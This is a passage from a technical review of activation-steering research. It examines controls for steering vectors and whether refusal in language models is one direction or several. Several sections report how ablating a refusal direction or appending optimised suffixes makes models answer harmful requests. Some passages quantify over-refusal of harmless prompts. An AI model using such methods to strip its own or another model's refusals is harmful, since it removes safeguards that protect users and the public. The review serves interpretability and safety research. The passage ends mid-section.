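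In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a vector meant to stop Qwen3 14B from agreeing with users' mistakes with 320 shuffled versions, all scaled to disrupt the model equally. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the learned one. Four had a larger effect than the learned vector, and their cosines with it were 0.80 to 0.93. The learned vector therefore missed the significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, though it had passed against random vectors.

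Collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$, $u$ the unit vector along their average, and rms the root mean square over pairs. The typical size of the cosine between a shuffled vector and the learned one is then approximately:

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

The number of pairs cancels out. $A$ is large when the individual differences point the same way, and Braun found that they do so for the vectors that steer best. The better a vector steers, therefore, the more its shuffled versions resemble it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines alongside the result, which requires no further runs of the model. A learned vector that beats its shuffled versions despite high cosines has passed a hard test, and one that narrowly fails may have been compared with near-copies of itself.

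### Vectors matched for disruption

Models are much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model's output by very different amounts. A random vector may have no effect on the behaviour because it hardly affects the model. To correct for this, researchers adjust the random vector's length until it disrupts the output on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vector does, measured by KL divergence.

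In Luo and colleagues' experiment, random vectors that caused as much disruption as the learned vector also had an effect in the intended direction, averaging 26.5% of the learned vector's. About a quarter of the apparent success could therefore be obtained by disturbing the model equally strongly in a random direction.

Raj's matched controls had almost no effect on average, but that average may hide a similar drift because it combines settings that steer towards a behaviour with settings that steer away from it. If any disturbance made a model slightly more sycophantic, the change would count as a gain in the first group and a loss in the second, and the two could cancel out. The two studies also used different models, behaviours and doses, so their results may not conflict.

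Luo and colleagues also plotted the effect of 960 control vectors against their cosine with the learned vector. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3, more than 70 degrees away, had on average 73% of the learned vector's effect, rising to 85% at a cosine of 0.5 and 97% at 0.9. A large effect can therefore leave the direction poorly determined, and a researcher who found any of these vectors first might well have reported it as the direction for the behaviour. The curve covers one behaviour at one layer of one model and pools three kinds of control vector, so it may look different for refusal.

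### A vector for a rival target

A vector may work through something more general than its name suggests, and comparing it with random vectors cannot detect this. For example, a vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, might succeed because it makes the model discuss ethics of any kind. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, therefore compared a Kantian vector with one for utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. They made each vector by subtracting the activations under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction to apply the framework. Another language model then scored every reply from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework.

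Xu and Sun tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight dilemmas not used to build the vectors. A written instruction to use one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, changing the gap between them by 0.75 to 1 point. The vectors moved both scores together, and swapping the Kantian vector for the utilitarian one changed either score by at most a few hundredths of a point. Xu and Sun had set 1/12 of a point as the smallest useful difference, and the upper confidence bounds on the changes from swapping vectors were below two-thirds of that. At the lower of two doses, between a fifth and more than half of the matched pairs of replies were identical word for word.

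These doses were small, at most half the length of the average difference between the two instructions. In the Qwen model, most of the identical replies were what the model would have written without steering. But stronger steering changed the results only slightly. At up to twice the length of that average difference, no pair of vectors produced more than about a sixth of the separation that the written instructions did.

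The geometry explains why. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a specific part:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

Here the specific part $d$ accounted for only 5–8% of each vector's squared length, so the cosine between the two vectors was 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part $s$ resembled the vector for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. A random vector lacks $s$, so if $s$ has any effect, both vectors will appear to work when compared with a random one. On the dilemmas Xu and Sun used for development, three edits met a standard that included beating random vectors, but none favoured its own framework over the rival.

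Xu and Sun's vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, do pass the rival test. At twice the full length, each moved replies towards its own tone in all three models. They also shared much less of their direction than the ethical vectors did. The test can therefore detect a difference when there is one, so the failure of the ethical vectors is informative.

### The same answers under different letters

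Many steering studies use multiple-choice questions, where a vector might favour an answer's letter instead of its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. When the researchers computed the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector for "expected" should now favour that word's new letter. If it still favours C, it is at least partly a vector for the letter.

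| Meaning of A, B and C | Shift towards the intended meaning | Shift towards the original letter |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| expected, taboo, normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| normal, expected, taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |

The figures are changes in the difference between two answers' log-likelihoods, averaged over four models. The intended effect shrank under two relabellings, vanished under one and reversed under two, while the effect on the original letter stayed large throughout. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length, so this simplest control would not have revealed the problem.

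The letter effect depended heavily on where Gao and colleagues took the activations. The original vectors came from just before the answer, after the model had read the list of options. When they took the activations from the end of the description of the situation instead, the letter effect fell by 98%. In the original vectors, the component to which the model's choice of letter was most sensitive had 15.4% of the squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect.

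The result varies by dataset and model. On a dataset of actions labelled bad, acceptable or good, steering followed an option's meaning more than its letter under all five relabellings. In a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen was the only one of the four models that followed meaning more closely than letters. A researcher therefore has to run the check for each model and task.

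Testing a vector on free-text replies removes the answer letters altogether. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for refusal, hallucination and sycophancy in two Llama-2 chat models, all computed from multiple-choice answers. The refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers towards the refusing option but had no detectable effect on written replies (a change of −0.13 in the judges' rating, with a 95% interval of −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector failed on multiple-choice questions but made written replies more sycophantic, by 1.11 points.

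### New prompts and mirrored prompts

A test on new prompts proves more when those prompts differ more from the original ones. In Raj's study, the average gain was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new questions from the same datasets. But when Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on questions about politics, or the reverse, only nine of 16 combinations had a clear effect in the intended direction.

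Luo and colleagues tested their kind of vector on 1,024 new factual claims from another source. It didn't help any of the three models choose the right answer more often, although in Qwen it shifted the scores of the two answers in the intended direction.

Luo and colleagues then tried pairs of prompts in which the user asserted something false in one and the corresponding truth in the other. A vector for factual accuracy should help in the first case and do no harm in the second. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. All four combinations of model and scoring method showed improvement when the user was wrong, so a study that used only those prompts would have reported success. In three of the four, the model also did worse when the user was right, which suggests that the vector mainly made it contradict people.

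### Dose and sign

If a direction represents how strongly a model tends towards a behaviour, then adding more of the vector should increase the behaviour, and adding the reversed vector should reduce it. Luo and colleagues' vector passed this test on the original data, with an effect of +4.23 for the vector and −3.90 for its exact reverse. A disturbance that only disrupts the model would be unlikely to produce such nearly equal and opposite effects.

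Raj's free-text experiments include a clear failure. A language model rated replies from 0 to 4 for three behaviours, with 24 prompts per behaviour in each model.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy increased with steering towards it and decreased with steering away from it. Steering in either direction made the models fabricate more, as one would expect if the vector mostly damaged them. Steering away from refusal reduced it somewhat, but steering towards it didn't increase it.

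Damage also grows with dose. At settings meant to limit losses on the three protected tests to 3 percentage points, accuracy on school mathematics, which was not a protected test, fell by 10.2 points on average. The models also got worse at predicting ordinary text as the dose increased (a rank correlation of 0.82). A dose curve therefore needs an accompanying measure of general ability, on tasks that were not used to choose the dose.

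### The refusal direction's record

Arditi and colleagues published their result before most of these studies, and their main experiments include only some of the controls. Later work adds several of the missing ones.

| Control | Arditi and colleagues | Later evidence on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | None in the main experiments | Winninger removed random directions, with no effect in two larger Qwen models |
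| Shuffled labels | None in the main experiments | Raj, for multiple-choice vectors, pooled with six other behaviours |
| Equal disruption | A limit on disruption, but no matched vector | Raj, with the same restriction |
| Rival target | None in the main experiments | Apparently none |
| Changed answer format | Free text, scored in two ways | Replies in 14 languages |
| New prompts | Separate prompt collections | New requests, languages and reasoning models |
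| Dose and sign | Removal and addition | Marshall and colleagues varied the dose |

The evidence from new prompts is strong. To compute the vectors, Arditi and colleagues drew harmful prompts from three collections. They used a fourth collection to choose among the vectors and a fifth for the main test, after removing any overlap. The harmless prompts were less varied, since they all came from the Alpaca dataset.

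Arditi and colleagues' experiments used ordinary requests and free-text replies, so multiple-choice letters cannot explain their result either. Removing the direction found in English also stopped refusals in Thai and Japanese, which suggests that the direction does more than promote the usual opening words of an English refusal. Gao and colleagues and Raj got weak free-text results for refusal, but they used vectors computed from multiple-choice answers, so their results are little evidence about the direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

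The evidence from random vectors is weaker than it looks. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, the component of an activation along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. Removing it changes very little, so the model would be expected to keep refusing. A fairer control would remove as much as ablating the refusal direction does, but along another direction in which activations vary widely. For addition, random vectors that disrupt the model as much as the refusal direction does would show whether these models tend to refuse whenever something disturbs them strongly. Replies that warn about the dangers of yoga make this unlikely, but measuring the tendency requires the control.

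The most informative addition would be a comparison with a second behaviour, perhaps another way of not answering, such as asking the user to clarify the request or admitting ignorance. A researcher could compute a vector for each behaviour against the same harmless prompts, add each vector in turn to the model's activations, and score every reply for both behaviours. If the two vectors had the same effects, the refusal direction would be better described as representing a general tendency not to answer.

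Makelov and colleagues' check is also feasible. It would remove the part of the refusal direction that the important later components don't read, then test whether the rest still controls refusal. Cheng and colleagues have already identified the components that respond to an added refusal vector in three small models, so the test could start with those models.

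## Is refusal one direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues found one direction in each model they tested that stops refusals when removed and causes them when added. Researchers have since found several directions that do this in a single model. They have also found that different kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime and declining to answer an unclear question, correspond to different directions. These results conflict less than they seem to, because many directions may be able to control refusal even though one is enough.

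### Cones of refusal directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for directions by gradient descent on the model's replies. Adding a direction had to cause refusals, and ablating it had to stop them while leaving the replies to harmless requests almost unchanged, as measured by the KL divergence.

In seven Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, ablating the optimised direction produced harmful answers about as often as ablating the difference-in-means direction, but with fewer side effects. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, ablating the optimised direction scored 75.7% on harmful requests, and ablating the difference-in-means direction scored 76.2%. The model's TruthfulQA score fell from 70.8 to 67.9 with the optimised direction and to 63.3 with the difference-in-means direction. Much of the loss on TruthfulQA can therefore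 be avoided while still removing refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of such directions. They took $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and considered everything reachable by adding positive amounts of them:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This region is a concept cone if every direction in it controls refusal, meaning that adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it stops refusals without changing the model's behaviour on harmless requests. If $b_1$ points east and $b_2$ points north, the cone is the north-east quarter of the plane. The subspace is the whole plane, including directions such as (0.6, −0.8) that might increase one component while reducing the other.

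Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one. The weakest directions became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, especially in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, different directions also worked on different prompts. Trying a few directions on each prompt and choosing the best result broke more refusals than randomly sampling the same number of replies with one direction and choosing the best.

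A single refusal mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose activations have two entries, harmful requests give (3, 3), harmless ones give (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the entries add up to more than 4. For a harmful request, ablating the first entry leaves (0, 3), ablating the second leaves (3, 0), and ablating the diagonal leaves (0, 0), so the model answers in all three cases. Adding a vector of length 5 in any of these directions to a harmless activation brings the sum to at least 5, so the model refuses. Every direction with no negative entries passes both the ablation and addition tests, even though the model's decision depends only on the sum.

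With five entries, ablating one would remove only a fifth of the sum, which might not be enough. Directions along the edges of a cone should therefore fail before the mixtures in its interior, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

### Perpendicular directions that interact

If two directions $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, ablating $v$ at one layer doesn't change the projection on $r$ at that layer. But it can change the projection on $r$ after the next layer, because what that layer adds along $r$ can depend on the projection on $v$. Suppose $v$ points along an activation's first entry and $r$ along its second, and the next layer adds half of the first entry to the second. The activation (2, 1) then becomes (2, 2). If we ablate $v$ beforehand, the activation is (0, 1) and the layer leaves it unchanged, so the projection on $r$ ends up as 1 instead of 2.

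Wollschläger and colleagues found such interactions when they searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer $l$:

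$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda), \qquad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu)$$

They changed the search to penalize violations of this condition, measured at the last token of harmful prompts in the first 90% of layers. The search then found several directions one after another, each approximately independent of the mean difference and of all earlier directions. Ablating any reported direction prevented more refusals than ablating random vectors, but later directions worked less well. The first succeeded roughly a third of the time, compared with 53% to 80% for the mean difference in the seven models. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the mean difference.

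Prompts can also move activations along the first of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that, when appended to a harmful request, made the model comply and reduced the component along the direction. They found strings that did both, with a 36% success rate. The direction is therefore not idle in the way Makelov and colleagues warned about. However, the search also rewarded compliance directly, so the smaller component may not have caused the model to comply.

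Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The example with the sum suggests a more cautious conclusion, because its two entries would count as independent even though the model has only one rule for refusing. Neither entry affects the other, and in a real activation, with thousands of other entries, ablating one would barely change the activation's cosine with the other. Ablating both would also reduce the sum more than ablating one.

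The search may also favour similar mechanisms. Its target texts came from the same models with the difference-in-means direction added or removed, so it rewarded directions with the same effects. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets for every search may have limited the variety of mechanisms they could find.

### Eleven reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 sets of prompts that call for a refusal or another kind of non-answer. Six cover safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests for things a text model can't do, or prompts that assume it has a body or a personal life. Two contain prompts that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last contains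 harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse because they sound dangerous.

For each set, Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones. They describe the typical cosine similarity between these directions in Gemma 2 9B as 0.4 to 0.6, though almost half of the 55 pairs exceed 0.6. The similarities range from −0.06 between incomplete requests and wrongly refused ones to 0.92 between hate speech and crime. The safety and content directions form one cluster, and the directions for impossible or unclear requests form another.

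### How noise lowers a cosine

Two estimates of the same direction can differ when they are made from few prompts, so a cosine of 0.5 between two estimates does not necessarily mean that the true directions differ.

Suppose an activation has $d$ entries, each varying independently between prompts with variance $\sigma^2$. The average over $n$ prompts then has an error of variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each entry. A difference between two averages has twice that, so the squared length of its error is about $2d\sigma^2/n$. If $\delta$ is the true difference, two estimates from separate prompts have a cosine of approximately:

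$$\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n}$$

If an activation vector has 4,096 entries, each with a variance of 1, and each set has 32 prompts, then a true difference in means of length 16 gives a signal of $16^2 = 256$ and noise of $2 \times 4096 / 32 = 256$. Two independent measurements of this one direction would have a cosine of $256 / (256 + 256) = 0.5$, so a researcher could get vectors 60 degrees apart.

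Using the same harmless prompts for both estimates raises the cosine to (256 + 128)/512 = 0.75, because the estimates then share half of their noise. If the two true differences were perpendicular, the shared noise alone would give their estimates a cosine of 128/512 = 0.25.

Researchers therefore need to know each direction's split-half reliability, which is the cosine between two estimates of it from separate halves of the same kind of prompts. If the hate speech and crime directions each had a reliability of only 0.5, a cosine of 0.5 between them would be no evidence that they differ. Dividing the observed cosine by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities approximately corrects for the unreliability, and in this case would give 0.5/0.5 = 1.

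Joad and colleagues drew repeated samples of 32 prompts within each category and found average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. So there is much less noise in these activations than in the example, and correcting a cosine of 0.5 would raise it only to about 0.51. Some of the samples must have overlapped, since the hate-speech collection has only 50 prompts. But directions from 100 non-overlapping samples of a larger pool had a similar average cosine, 0.96, with a direction computed from almost 20,000 prompts.

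The directions differ, but their similarities are harder to interpret because ten of the 11 sets used the same pool of harmless prompts. If harmless, incomplete and criminal requests were the corners of an equilateral triangle, the arrows from the harmless corner to the other two would be 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5, even though incomplete and criminal requests would be no closer to each other than to harmless ones. A cosine of around 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of refusal have anything in common, while the 0.92 between hate speech and crime is much stronger evidence.

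The prompts' topics could also explain the differences. When a language model sorted the prompts by subject, most subjects occurred in many categories, with politics and law in all 11. Joad and colleagues also had prompts rewritten to keep their topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions and steered Gemma with them on 50 harmful requests. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26. The other five rewrites changed the number of refusals of the intended kind by −3 to +7, which gives little support to the paper's conclusion that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing.

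### The same refusal rate for different reasons

Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that Gemma refused half of each without steering. At the highest steering strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse almost everything. Any vector that did this would get the same scores, so lower strengths are more informative.

| Direction added to Gemma | Refused at dose 30 (harmful, harmless) | Refused at dose 60 (harmful, harmless) |
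|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 98%, 66% | 100%, 100% |
| Hate speech | 98%, 65% | 100%, 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 95%, 38% | 100%, 66% |
| Indeterminate requests | 96%, 40% | 98%, 71% |
| Incomplete requests | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% |

The directions clearly differ at equal doses, but the crime direction at dose 30 gives almost the same pair of figures as the direction for humanising requests at dose 60. This supports Joad and colleagues' view that the directions share one trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, and that some move the model farther along it at the same dose. It is harder to explain why Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of the harmless prompts at dose 10, the lowest dose, which is fewer than with no steering.

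The scoring also makes the directions look more alike. The classifier often counted replies that asked for clarification as refusals, though human judges disagreed with each other about such replies. When a language model sorted the refusals by the reason they gave, the directions differed sharply. With the direction for humanising requests, all of Gemma's refusals of 25 harmful prompts cited the limits of an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% said the request was unclear, and with the crime direction, 88% cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where safety was the most common reason even with the humanising direction (48%).

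Vectors for different ways of not answering each stop the model from answering, but they tend to produce different kinds of excuse. The original refusal experiments did not compare refusal with a rival behaviour, and this comparison comes close to doing so.

Removing a direction separates the kinds of refusal more clearly. Joad and colleagues ablated a single direction derived from safety prompts, then tested Gemma on 47 prompts of each kind that it had previously refused. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety and content category, and 4% of the harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous. It still refused 34% to 45% of the impossible or unclear requests, so more than half of its refusals of these requests depended on the safety direction, and the rest had some other basis. The other two models mostly refused between 30% and 50% of the impossible or unclear requests,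 with lows of 11% and 15%, but these rates have no proper baseline because the prompts were chosen for Gemma's refusals.

Most of the 11 directions were poor at removing refusals, even when they induced them well. In Gemma, each removed between 0% and 14% of refusals in a mixed test. The choice of prompts may explain part of this. The direction from one safety collection removed 1.8% of refusals, while a direction from a different selection of 32 harmful prompts in the same collection removed 75.8%. A category direction's failure to remove refusals is therefore weak evidence that the category has its own mechanism.

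Joad and colleagues also report in their main results that a direction built by drawing prompts from all 11 categories in turn stops 87% of refusals in Qwen 7B, 70% in Llama 3 8B and 81% in Gemma. In their detailed results, however, these figures belong to other selections of prompts, and the directions that drew prompts from each category in turn averaged 35%, 38% and 46%. A better selection, restricted to short questions that the model clearly refused, stopped 96% of Gemma's safety refusals but only 35% of its other refusals.

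### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what the directions have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. The dictionary for Gemma had 16,384 features.

For each category, they compared how often each feature was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered. They averaged the directions of the ten features with the largest gaps and added the result to the model's activations. In Gemma, this raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, much as the ordinary directions did, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. Reconstructions from the selected features had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the ordinary directions.

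Joad and colleagues listed the top 1,000 features for each of 11 categories, and between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. They describe these shared features as a reusable core, supplemented by features for particular subjects or styles of refusal. The different directions would then be different mixtures of largely the same features, which would explain why steering along any of them has similar effects.

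The overlap is less conclusive than it looks. Each list contains 1,000 features, 100 times as many as were used for steering. If fewer than 1,000 features distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, the rest of each list consists of features with scores near zero, which could be the same in every list for reasons unrelated to refusal. The features' meanings also depend on the examples used to interpret them. GPT-4 labelled one feature as requests for harmful public messages when given examples from the combined data, but labelled the same feature as requests for unsupported media when given examples from another set.

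### Counting the directions needed

Wang and colleagues, whose tests of refusal on instruction found that five directions were not enough, define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Let $S(k)$ be the share of coherent replies that show the intended behaviour when $k$ directions are added or removed. The dimensionality is $t$ if:

$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \;\text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \;\text{ for } k \ge t$$

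Both conditions must hold for adding and for removing. By this standard, refusal of harmful requests has a dimensionality of 1 in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. This is compatible with a five-dimensional cone, because Wang and colleagues count the directions needed, while a cone contains all the directions that would work. They also found that different extraction methods gave different directions with similar control over refusal.

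They put the dimensionality of general refusal above 5, but this result is less secure. Finding one direction that works proves that one is enough, but if five directions from a particular method fail, a different method might still find five that work.

Their two experiments also used different contrasts. For harmful requests, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before the model had written anything. For general refusal, they compared activations at the end of two complete replies to the same harmless question, one a refusal and the other an answer. The resulting directions may represent having just written a refusal, which may differ from what leads a model to refuse. In Llama, removing these directions failed even on ordinary harmful requests, which a single direction from the first contrast could control, so the choice of contrast probably explains part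 of the failure.

But the directions from the first contrast also failed when the model was following an instruction to refuse everything. A fairer comparison would be between harmless prompts with and without that instruction, using activations from the end of the prompt in both cases.

One direction is not always enough for harmful requests either. When Winninger removed directions from Qwen 3 8B, a reasoning model, the rate of harmful answers was 20% with one removed, 62% with three and 73% with five. In Qwen 3 14B, removing five gave a rate of only 19%. The first direction mattered most, since removing the others without it had much less effect. It was also the only one that reliably caused refusals when added. The second caused some refusals but soon reduced the output to nonsense, and the rest did almost nothing. These later directions may help sustain a refusal but be unable to start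 one, or removing them may cause damage that indirectly weakens refusal.

### Harmful questions and unanswerable ones

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. It uses 213 sets of four requests with the same topic and format. For example, a user might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, or of a real person whose number is private. Each of these requests has its own control, which changes the target so that the model can properly answer. Separate controls avoid the similarity that can arise when both kinds of refusal are compared with the same harmless prompts.

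The study used Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each trained further on both kinds of refusal. In all six models, the mean differences for knowledge and safety refusals were similar, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Agreement was no higher at any other layer.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on a common direction halfway between the two. This adds no new evidence, because the projection follows from the cosine $c$:

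$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

A cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92, and even perpendicular directions would give 0.71.

A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly. A probe trained on the knowledge cases classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on what the two kinds of refusal have in common. Another possible explanation is that the model processes some of the knowledge prompts as unsafe, since a request for a fictional person's phone number may sound like an invasion of privacy.

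In their account, a model's earlier layers determine that it will refuse, and its last layers determine the reason it gives. The final-layer directions are consistent with this. When Son and colleagues multiplied the common direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token, it raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and lowered the score of "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". In a matched example, adding the knowledge-specific part led to replies about missing information, while adding the safety-specific part led to replies about rules and harm.

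The evidence for the order of events is weaker. The two kinds of refusal differ along the knowledge-specific direction mainly in the last layers, but activations usually grow longer with depth, and Son and colleagues did not rescale their measurements to account for this. The two directions already differ at the layer where they are most similar, which is in the first half of the network. The model may therefore represent the reason for a refusal well before the last layers.

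### One knob, many representations

Many directions can control one decision if later layers combine them. In the earlier example, where harmful requests give (3, 3) and harmless ones give (0, 0), we can consider three rules that the later layers might follow. The rules differ in what happens when we ablate the first entry of a harmful activation or add 5 to the first entry of a harmless one.

| The model refuses when | Ablating one entry stops refusal | Adding to one entry causes refusal |
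|---|---|---|
| either entry exceeds 2 | No | Yes |
| both entries exceed 2 | Yes | No |
| the entries add up to more than 4 | Yes | Yes |

Adding any direction in a concept cone causes refusals and removing it stops them, which fits only the sum. Most of Joad and colleagues' category directions in Gemma behave more like the first rule, since adding them causes refusals but removing them stops few. Winninger's later directions resemble the second, since removing them reduces refusals but adding them doesn't cause any. A real model probably combines such rules, so there may be no single number of refusal directions.

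Cheng and colleagues found that dissimilar vectors share circuits, which supports the idea that different directions lead to the same decision by a common route. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a probe's refusal direction and the direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature have a cosine of 0.25. Pushing activations along the two directions activates different sets of features, but the effects on behaviour are indistinguishable.

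Directions for different reasons to refuse can also share a component that controls whether the model refuses. For example, a direction for incomplete requests and a direction for crimes may both contribute to the decision not to answer, while their other components influence what the model writes next. Counting refusals measures only the decision, so it would miss those differences in wording.

A dose experiment could test this more directly. It would use two perpendicular directions that cause equally many refusals at the same dose, and add both at half that dose. If later layers add up the contributions, the combination should cause about as many refusals as either direction alone at the full dose. If each direction has to cross its own threshold, the combination should cause far fewer.

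## Does the direction stand for refusing or for recognising harm?

The usual refusal direction comes from subtracting a model's activations on harmless prompts that it answers from its activations on harmful prompts that it refuses. The direction could therefore represent the harm in the request, the coming refusal, or a mixture of the two. The original experiments don't settle this. For example, when adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list the benefits of yoga, it may have triggered a refusal that the model then justified, or it may have made the model represent yoga as harmful. To separate these possibilities, researchers need harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

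### The two-by-two design

Arditi and colleagues dropped harmful prompts from their data if a model was more likely to answer than to refuse them, and harmless prompts if it was more likely to refuse than to answer them. This makes the contrast cleaner, but harm and refusal then always occur together in the remaining data.

Suppose that harm adds (2, 0) to an activation and a coming refusal adds (0, 3). The average activations for the four kinds of prompt are:

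| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Harmless | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

The usual method subtracts (0, 0) from (2, 3), which gives (2, 3), a mixture of harm and refusal. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts, all of which the model answers, gives (2, 0), which is harm alone. Comparing refused with answered prompts, all of which are harmless, gives (0, 3), which is refusal alone. If the two effects add up, as they do here, it doesn't matter which row or column is used.

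Simple addition is only an approximation for real prompts. A harmful request that a model answers is probably milder or more obscure than one it refuses, and a harmless request that it refuses often sounds dangerous. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also reports that the directions for mistaken refusals vary with the task and span more dimensions, while the directions for refusing harmful requests are much the same across tasks.

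### Two tokens, two groupings

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected all four kinds of prompt for chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. They had noticed that the models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the template tokens that follow the instruction, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

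At each of the two positions, they found the centre $c_{\mathrm{HR}}$ of the harmful prompts that the model refused and the centre $c_{\mathrm{HA}}$ of the harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which centre the other two kinds of prompt were closer to. One version of the measure is a difference between cosine similarities:

$$s(x) = \cos(x, c_{\mathrm{HR}}) - \cos(x, c_{\mathrm{HA}})$$

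At the last instruction token, activations grouped by whether the prompt was harmful. Harmful prompts that the model answered were closer to the harmful ones it refused, and harmless prompts that it refused were closer to the harmless ones it answered. At the last template token, activations grouped instead by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also examined the neighbouring tokens, and the last instruction token was the only one where activations grouped by harm in all the models. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate vectors from template tokens, so on this evidence the direction they found mostly stands for refusing.

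Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the second grouping. A model might refuse a harmless request because it misclassifies the request as harmful. Its activations at the template token would then group with those of other refused prompts, even if they represented only the model's judgement of harm.

The first grouping has a different weakness, which is that instructions end in different tokens, unlike the template, and a direction computed at the end of the instruction can pick up that difference. In 71 of the 75 training runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the instruction's last token explained the projections on a harm direction of this kind. For example, if harmless instructions usually ended in a full stop and harmful ones didn't, the direction might partly represent punctuation.

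### A question that reverses the usual reply

The groupings are only correlations, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. Their harmfulness direction is the mean difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts at the last instruction token, and their refusal direction comes from the last template token. In Llama 2, the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one still made the models refuse harmless requests, as expected if recognising harm normally leads to refusal, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two directions.

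They needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm now calls for a word that normally opens a compliant reply. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

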